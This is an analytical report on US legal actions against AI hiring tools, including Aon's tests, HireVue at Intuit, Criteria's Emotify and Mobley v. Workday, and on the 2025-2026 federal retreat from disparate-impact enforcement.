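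Any problem with the traits in ADEPT-15 therefore carries over to the interview, and each step can add another. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers, so the model may score words the applicant never said. The ACLU also cites studies in which versions of BERT associated disability and Black names with negative language.

These studies tested the components, not Aon's product. The ACLU did not know which version of IBM's service Aon used, and Aon had customised BERT. The ACLU could find no public technical documentation, so it pieced together its account of the software largely from a patent and a doctoral dissertation by one of the developers. The evidence is good reason to test vidAssess-AI, but it doesn't show how large the errors are or whom they affect in practice.

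### gridChallenge and what a score gap means

The ACLU had results from gridChallenge itself. The test measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. In each of nine rounds, the applicant memorises the position and order of highlighted circles or arrows, does a distracting task such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical, and then tries to recall what she memorised. Scores run from 0 to 100.

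Aon had compared average scores by race and found that Black test-takers scored 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers. The gap was 0.38 for people of two or more ethnicities, 0.37 for Hispanic or Latino people and 0.35 for Asian people. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.48 puts the average Black test-taker at about the 32nd percentile of white test-takers.

However, adverse impact depends on how many people pass, and the ACLU had no selection rates from any employer. It cited research that gaps of this size can breach the four-fifths rule, but did not calculate pass rates for gridChallenge. The figures below are a new calculation from Aon's gap, not results reported by Aon or the ACLU. The calculation assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

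Suppose the employer sets the pass mark at the white average, so that 50 per cent of white applicants pass. That mark is 0.48 standard deviations above the Black average, and 31.6 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Dividing 31.6 by 50 gives a ratio of 0.63, well below four-fifths. Other pass marks give these results:

| White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
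|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.9% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 64.1% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 31.6% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 9.3% | 0.47 |

The ratio falls below four-fifths once the white pass rate drops under about 80 per cent. Employers who buy a test to shorten a long list of applicants will often pass a smaller share than that. Aon advertised that one customer had used its assessment to screen out 62 per cent of applicants.

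The 0.48 is only an estimate. The *Complaint* (2025) that the lawyer Roderick Cooks signed in a later lawsuit against Aon attributes the gridChallenge data to a 2018 sample of 350 people. If 50 of them were Black and 250 white, the margin of error would be about 0.3 in either direction. But the complaint also cites a gap of about 0.5 among some 8,000 people who took GAME, the test from which Aon developed gridChallenge, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The gap among applicants for a particular job may still be larger or smaller than in Aon's samples, and many employers combine several tests.

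Some of Aon's other cognitive tests had wider gaps between Black and white test-takers. The gap was 0.86 standard deviations on scales clues, which tests information processing, and 1.21 in one sample for switchChallenge, which tests deductive logic. Aon's own documents class a gap of 0.8 or more as large. On the same assumptions as before, if half of white applicants passed switchChallenge, only about 11 per cent of Black applicants would.

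These figures matter differently in the two actions. The vendor's own data is hard to reconcile with an unqualified promise of "no adverse impact," regardless of how any one customer used the scores, but a Title VII claim against an employer requires that employer's selection rates.

On disability, the ACLU cited meta-analyses in which autistic people scored lower on tests of working memory. As with ADEPT-15, it had no data on how autistic people score on gridChallenge itself.

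### Do cognitive tests predict performance?

Even a large racial gap in scores can be lawful if the scores predict job performance, so much depends on whether the test has been validated. Psychologists long regarded general cognitive ability as the best single predictor of job performance, and Aon relied on that belief when it built gridChallenge. Aon reasoned in its documentation that working memory should also predict performance, because it is the best predictor of cognitive ability.

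That doesn't follow from the correlations alone. If working memory correlated at 0.7 with cognitive ability and cognitive ability at 0.5 with performance, the correlation between working memory and performance could be anything from about -0.27 to 0.97. A low or negative figure is improbable, but only a study of people who took the test and then did the work would settle the question. In more than 70 pages of documentation, the ACLU found such a study only for GAME. The ACLU argued that those results could not be applied to the other test, because Aon's research suggested meaningful differences between the two. The lawyers in the 2025 lawsuit stress how similar the tests are, which helps their argument about the score gap but would also help Aon's argument about validation. An employer could avoid this dispute by running its own study.

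The belief about cognitive ability is also disputed. Researchers can usually observe job performance only among people an employer has hired. If the employer hired mainly high scorers, the range of scores is narrow and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would across all applicants, so psychologists adjust it upwards. The ACLU cites a 2022 paper by Paul Sackett and colleagues, who found that earlier researchers had adjusted too much and substantially overstated how well the tests predict performance. Other psychologists defend the larger adjustments. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the right adjustment depends on how selective the employers in the original studies were.

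Sackett's result makes it easier for a rejected applicant to argue that another method would serve the employer about as well with less adverse impact. Even with a smaller correlation, though, cognitive tests can still be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants. The ACLU took no position on whether Aon's validation was otherwise sufficient.

### Aon's reply

Aon has said little in public. A spokesperson told Legal Dive by email that the tools are meant to be fair to everyone and that their design follows "industry best practices" and EEOC, legal and professional guidelines. The spokesperson added that clients use the tests "in addition to other screenings and reviews".

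This is a fair objection to any claim that a gridChallenge score alone decides who gets a job. But Aon's documentation, quoted in the ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), recommends using the test early, to screen people out before steps such as résumé review. If an employer follows that advice, applicants who fail the test never reach the later steps. The statement does not address the score gaps or the retest figures.

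### The model cards and the case for outside research

The ACLU could cite those figures because Aon had posted its technical documents on a Norwegian support website. Aon disabled the link sometime after the EEOC charges. The ACLU had kept copies but knew of no other public source. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Aon removed the documents because of the charges.

In October 2024, the ACLU published model cards for gridChallenge, ADEPT-15 and vidAssess-AI. A model card is a short summary of what an automated system does and how its makers have tested it. Developers normally write their own, but the ACLU wrote these as an outsider. All three cards list "unknown" under employers known to use the tool. The ACLU also did not know whether any employer had validated ADEPT-15 or gridChallenge for its own jobs, or whether anyone had checked them for adverse impact by disability.

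Marissa Gerchick, a data scientist at the ACLU, and Akselrod explained in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (2024) that the cards were for researchers who might want to study the tools. They argued that researchers had studied big platforms such as LinkedIn and the models underneath many hiring tools, but very few of the hundreds of products that employers use to evaluate applicants. Regulators and lawyers could use studies of those products to find where discrimination is happening. The studies could also deter employers from buying a harmful tool, which would give its vendor a reason to fix it.

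Gerchick and Akselrod acknowledged that lack of access is the obstacle. Vendors and employers rarely disclose their data or design choices, so they often shape the research that does get done. Gerchick and Akselrod suggested adapting methods that civil rights groups have long used to test employers and landlords, such as matched pairs of fictitious applications. That could work for a résumé screener, but it is less suited to gridChallenge or ADEPT-15, because measuring working memory or personality requires a real person. Researchers would have to recruit volunteers, for instance autistic and non-autistic people with similar experience, and get them access to the test. Such a study could supply the missing scores, but employers would still have to provide the pass rates.

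### What became of the two actions

In June 2024 Cullen reported that both the EEOC and the FTC were investigating, though neither agency appears to have confirmed it publicly. The same month, the management-side law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack* (2024) that the EEOC charge would lead to a federal lawsuit. In August 2025 the firm still listed no lawsuit over Aon's tests.

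On 3 December 2025, Dustin Jones sued Aon and MarketStar, a Utah company that runs sales teams for other businesses, in federal court in Illinois. His lawyers are from Winston Cooks, not the ACLU. He is very probably the client in the ACLU's charges. Like that client, he is biracial and autistic and took the same two tests, and the EEOC charge he filed on 30 November 2023 matches the ACLU's account. But neither the ACLU nor the lawsuit makes the connection explicit.

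According to the *Complaint*, the EEOC dismissed Jones's charge and gave him notice of his right to sue. He then had 90 days to go to court. If he is the ACLU's client, the agency did not take up that client's case. In the suit, Jones seeks to represent Black and disabled applicants who took Aon's tests at MarketStar or elsewhere.

Jones applied to MarketStar in February 2023 for a job as a sales engineer. He took ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge six days later and had interviews that he thought went well, but heard nothing after 27 February. The interviews complicate his case because his lawyers describe an automated system that rejects low scorers before anyone reads their résumés, and he got past that stage. They allege only "upon information and belief" that the tests affected the final decision, so they would need MarketStar's records to show that someone used his scores after he met the recruiter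 and the sales staff.

The complaint also misapplies the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates. Jones's lawyers instead compare average scores, and allege adverse impact because the Black average was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Averages of 39 and 50 have a ratio of 0.78, but adding 50 points to every score and to the cutoff would raise the ratio to 0.89 without changing who passes. The calculation from the standard deviation gap is a valid way to argue adverse impact, but it cannot replace MarketStar's actual selection rates.

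The lawyers argue that Aon is liable as a vendor because it is an employment agency, an agent of the employer or an indirect employer. The coalition had asked the EEOC for guidance on these three theories in January 2024. No ruling in the case appears to be public.

The sources for this report don't give an outcome for the FTC complaint. Early in President Trump's second term, Akselrod told The Daily Dot that employers were "still on the hook for discriminatory AI tools", but she was not optimistic that the administration would strictly enforce civil rights law.

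## State complaints and the federal retreat from disparate impact, 2025 and 2026

Akselrod's doubts about federal enforcement soon proved justified. By the spring of 2025 the EEOC had withdrawn its documents on AI and job discrimination. HR Dive linked the withdrawal to President Trump's orders undoing the Biden administration's AI policy. On 23 April Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, the order told the EEOC, the FTC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and pushed them to drop pending cases and ask judges to lift court orders they had already won.

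*Trump's Attempt to Roll Back Key Civil Rights Enforcement Tool* (Hinger, Mimbela and Morris, 2025) reports that the EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would stop investigating complaints about neutral policies that may harm some groups more than others. The agency may have closed Dustin Jones's charge against Aon because of this change. If he met the 90-day deadline for suing, the EEOC's notice reached him no earlier than 4 September, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

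The EEOC retreated further in 2026. In July it moved to end the yearly demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers file (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Those reports count employees, not applicants, so they never contained the selection rates that a rejected applicant needs to show disparate impact. In October the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The October vote affects hiring software more directly, because a program can automatically apply a criminal-record filter to every applicant.

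### The Justice Department's argument

The administration set out its reasoning most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The Office issued the opinion on 9 June at the request of Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair.

The Office argues that disparate-impact liability gives employers an incentive to discriminate by race. An employer who finds that a test has adverse impact can keep the test and risk a lawsuit, or drop it because of who passed, which the Office regards as a decision based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. Because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, the Office argues,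 the government also may not pressure employers to do so. The Office sees this pressure as constant, since nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group.

The Office read the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII narrowly, as a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, but did not conclude that they must be eliminated. Under this reading, an employer has to show only that a practice rationally or helpfully serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The applicant must allege facts from the start showing that the particular practice caused the disparity. She must also prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, including on cost, and her claim fails if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

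A claim over a test like gridChallenge would then be very hard to win. Suppose an employer's records showed that Black applicants passed at 63 per cent of the rate for white applicants. The employer would need evidence that the test was valid under the Uniform Guidelines, but under the opinion it could rely on the presumption in favour of aptitude tests, and the lack of a study comparing gridChallenge scores with job performance would hardly matter.

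The Office's complaint about cost is reasonable. It counted 34 pieces of documentation that the Guidelines call essential for a study correlating scores with performance, and 19 to 25 for each of the other two kinds of validation. It also pointed out that an employer often can't know whether it needs a study until it has analysed its results by race. The same is true of the audits in the Civil Rights Standards.

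The presumption is harder to defend. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion with the worker in 1989, but Congress overrode that in 1991, as the Office acknowledges. Presuming that tests are job-related returns much of that burden to the worker. The Office also lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation as presumptively job-related, although the Court in *Griggs* rejected a general intelligence test and a high-school education requirement. The lower courts in *Griggs* had found no intent to discriminate. The Office argues that this finding was doubtful because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and then introduced the written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be so, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the assumption that there was no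 such intent.

The opinion also does not explain how an employer buying software should choose among equally accurate versions of a hiring model. The Office wrote that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, which suggests that choosing a version because it rejects fewer Black applicants would be unlawful. But the Office also treats refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact as a sign of discrimination.

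### The reply from Burrows and the ACLU

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replied in September in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argued that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects workers of every race, so it does not force employers to favour anyone. She also rejected the Office's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights, because that case was about deliberately using race to draw an electoral district.

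Burrows gave the example of a trucking company that had turned down women for driving jobs because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. The EEOC sued during Trump's first term and won the women relief in 2021.

Akselrod argues that having to justify an AI tool gives employers a reason to find out whether it works. An employer that does not expect to have to defend ADEPT-15, for example, has less reason to ask Aon about the test's poor retest figures.

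She is less persuasive on incentives. She wrote that the Justice Department had no evidence that the law forces employers to favour some groups, but an employer might still drop a valid test because validating it costs more than replacing it. Burrows and other former EEOC leaders had addressed this more directly in July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their statement as saying that the majority in *Ricci* had already resolved the supposed conflict. The majority ruled for the firefighters because New Haven lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to be liable. The Office answers that New Haven discarded the results anyway, but it relied mainly on court decisions and legal scholarship and gave no figures on how often employers do this.

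Three of Akselrod's colleagues wrote the ACLU's published reply to the executive order. Hinger and colleagues stressed that a disparate-impact case never rests on statistics alone, because the employer can still justify the policy. Akselrod commented on The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a paper on disparate impact and AI, but its author takes sole responsibility for the argument.

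### What an applicant can still use

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) warns that employers who follow it do so at their own risk, since only Congress can change the statute. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. That could change if the Supreme Court adopted the Office's reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers and scholars saw the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

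Disability claims are safer because the opinion interprets only Title VII and its constitutional objection is mostly about race. The Office expressly excluded age claims because age classifications are less constitutionally suspect. Its reasoning also has little force against the ADA, which already requires employers to treat some applicants differently by accommodating them. The executive order is broader, though, and "all contexts" could include investigations of how tests affect disabled people as a group.

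An applicant rejected by software must still file a charge before she can sue under Title VII. If the EEOC closes the charge without investigating, nobody has demanded the employer's records on her behalf, and she has to draft her lawsuit without the selection rates. The records may not exist either. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad audits in recent years.

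Ottaway's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias* (2025) reported that experts expected states and private plaintiffs to take the lead. Some places regulate hiring software specifically. New York City requires employers to audit and disclose automated tools, and Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability* noted that Colorado and Illinois had passed laws due to take effect in early 2026. But the ACLU based its Colorado and California complaints on general discrimination statutes, which apply to a test whether or not it uses AI.

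### D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the legal group Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who has made only her initials public. She uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. According to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), the complaint alleges that Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which supplies Intuit's video interview platform, violated the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the ADA and Title VII. The announcement quotes Vedan Anthony-North, a fellow in Akselrod's programme, but not Akselrod.

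D.K. (2025) describes her experience at Intuit in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*. She joined in late 2019 to help customers with tax questions. In her first year, software that checked how closely employees followed call scripts gave her an unusually low score. The software had not recognised her speech accurately, and Intuit moved her to work that didn't involve phone calls. Intuit promoted her in 2021. Two years later, as a member of its accessibility team, she warned that HireVue's platform was difficult for deaf applicants.

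In spring 2024 she had to use the platform herself to apply for a job as a seasonal manager. She asked for captions written by a person. Intuit told her that HireVue had built-in subtitles, but these did not cover all the audio, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which were full of errors. Intuit rejected her weeks later, with feedback advising her to be more concise, adapt her style to different audiences and "practice active listening".

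HireVue and Intuit deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was based on a mistake about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". An Intuit spokesperson said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

Friedman's answer does not affect the claim about captions. If D.K. could not follow the questions, her answers would have suffered whether software or a person judged them. The dispute on that claim is whether Intuit's subtitles were an adequate accommodation, and her account suggests they were not.

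The claim about scoring depends on what technology Intuit used. According to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025), the complaint alleges that the platform scored each candidate and that AI generated the feedback. The theory is that speech recognition produced a faulty transcript of D.K.'s answers, and that software then marked her down based on that transcript. Advice to give "concise and direct answers" is consistent with that theory, but a human reviewer who had trouble understanding her could also have given it. If a person did the scoring, the case against HireVue would be much weaker, but Intuit might still have to explain why it penalised a deaf accent.

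Public Justice wrote that speech recognition is "known to perform worse" for deaf and non-white speakers, including Indigenous speakers of English, but its announcement gives no error rates. Researchers usually calculate an error rate by adding up the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and dividing by the number of words spoken. If D.K. gave a 100-word answer and the transcript had 12 wrong words, 6 missing and 2 extra, the error rate would be 20 per cent.

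An average for deaf speakers would support her case, but her own recording would be better evidence. A person could transcribe it accurately and, if software did score the interview, run both that transcript and the automated one through it. A higher score for the accurate transcript would show that recognition errors had lowered her score. That would help her ADA claim, which can rest on what happened to one person. To show disparate impact by race under Title VII, she would also need results for other Indigenous applicants, and a single employer may have too few of them to distinguish a real gap from chance.

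### Emotify and medical questions before a job offer

The ACLU and its Northern California affiliate filed a later complaint with the California Civil Rights Department on 6 October 2026. The ACLU (2026) asked the department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a vendor of hiring tests, and focused on Emotify, which Criteria markets as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

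The ACLU alleges that this closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions. It argues that Emotify is therefore likely to reveal a disability, so using it before a conditional job offer probably amounts to a disability-related inquiry or a medical examination. The ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act ban both at that stage.

This claim differs from a disparate impact claim because giving the test is itself the violation, whatever the results. Suppose 100 people apply for a bookkeeping job and take Emotify, and the autistic applicants pass at the same rate as everyone else. There is no adverse impact, but if Emotify is a medical examination, the employer still broke the law by giving it before making an offer. The ACLU can make this argument without pass rates, which it lacked in the Aon case.

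It is hard to say how closely a hiring test must resemble a clinical test to count as a medical examination. Clinicians test memory, but few people would call every memory test in hiring a medical examination. People can also be bad at reading faces for reasons unrelated to disability. Employers may ask before an offer whether someone can perform job-related functions, so Criteria could argue that Emotify measures an ability some jobs require. That argument would be plausible for a counsellor but not for a bookkeeper.

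Even so, the argument is stronger here than it was for ADEPT-15, because Aon's test asked applicants about reading faces, while Emotify has them do it. The EEOC's lenient view of questions about optimism therefore does little to help Criteria. How well Emotify's scores separate autistic people from others would matter more. If they do so about as well as a clinical test, it is hard to deny that the scores reveal a disability. But if the scores barely differ between the two groups, both this argument and the ACLU's other claim, that Emotify screens out autistic applicants, become weaker.

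Akselrod said that a test so close to clinical tools is "patently unlawful in the early stages of a hiring process". In describing the complaint, the ACLU says only that using Emotify "could violate" the two laws. Its concerns about race mostly involve other Criteria products, including a cognitive test and AI tools for video interviews and for monitoring applicants during tests. The ACLU argues that the AI tools can work worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers.

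### Whether the vendor is liable

Akselrod also said that vendors, like employers, have a legal duty to vet their tests. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main case on whether courts will hold vendors to that duty. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

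After the dismissal in January 2024, Mobley amended his claims, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed that July. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software to screen applicants, but rejected the argument that it was liable as an employment agency, which was the basis for vendor liability in the Civil Rights Standards.

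Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the lawsuit. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not apply when both the applicant and the job were outside the state. Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, she had called the company's position "odd" at an earlier hearing because it would apparently expose Workday to the laws of every state and country where its customers' applicants live. If other courts follow her, applicants across the country could use California law against a vendor based in California, even while federal agencies decline to pursue disparate impact.

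Lin also allowed an ADA claim that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Someone who spent a year in cancer treatment may have such a gap, and a model can learn to lower an applicant's score for it without any medical information. Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications, not at protected traits, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Excluding protected traits does not rebut the proxy claim, because an employment gap is not itself a protected trait. The testing might rebut it if Workday has checked results for disabled applicants, but employers often cannot identify them.

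Workday also says that its tools do not make hiring decisions. Whether they do is central to the agency theory, and the evidence may support Workday for some customers but not others, depending on how far each employer lets the software reject applicants. The June ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not find that Workday had discriminated. It does not bind the Illinois court hearing Jones's case against Aon, in which his lawyers also argue that the vendor acted as the employer's agent.
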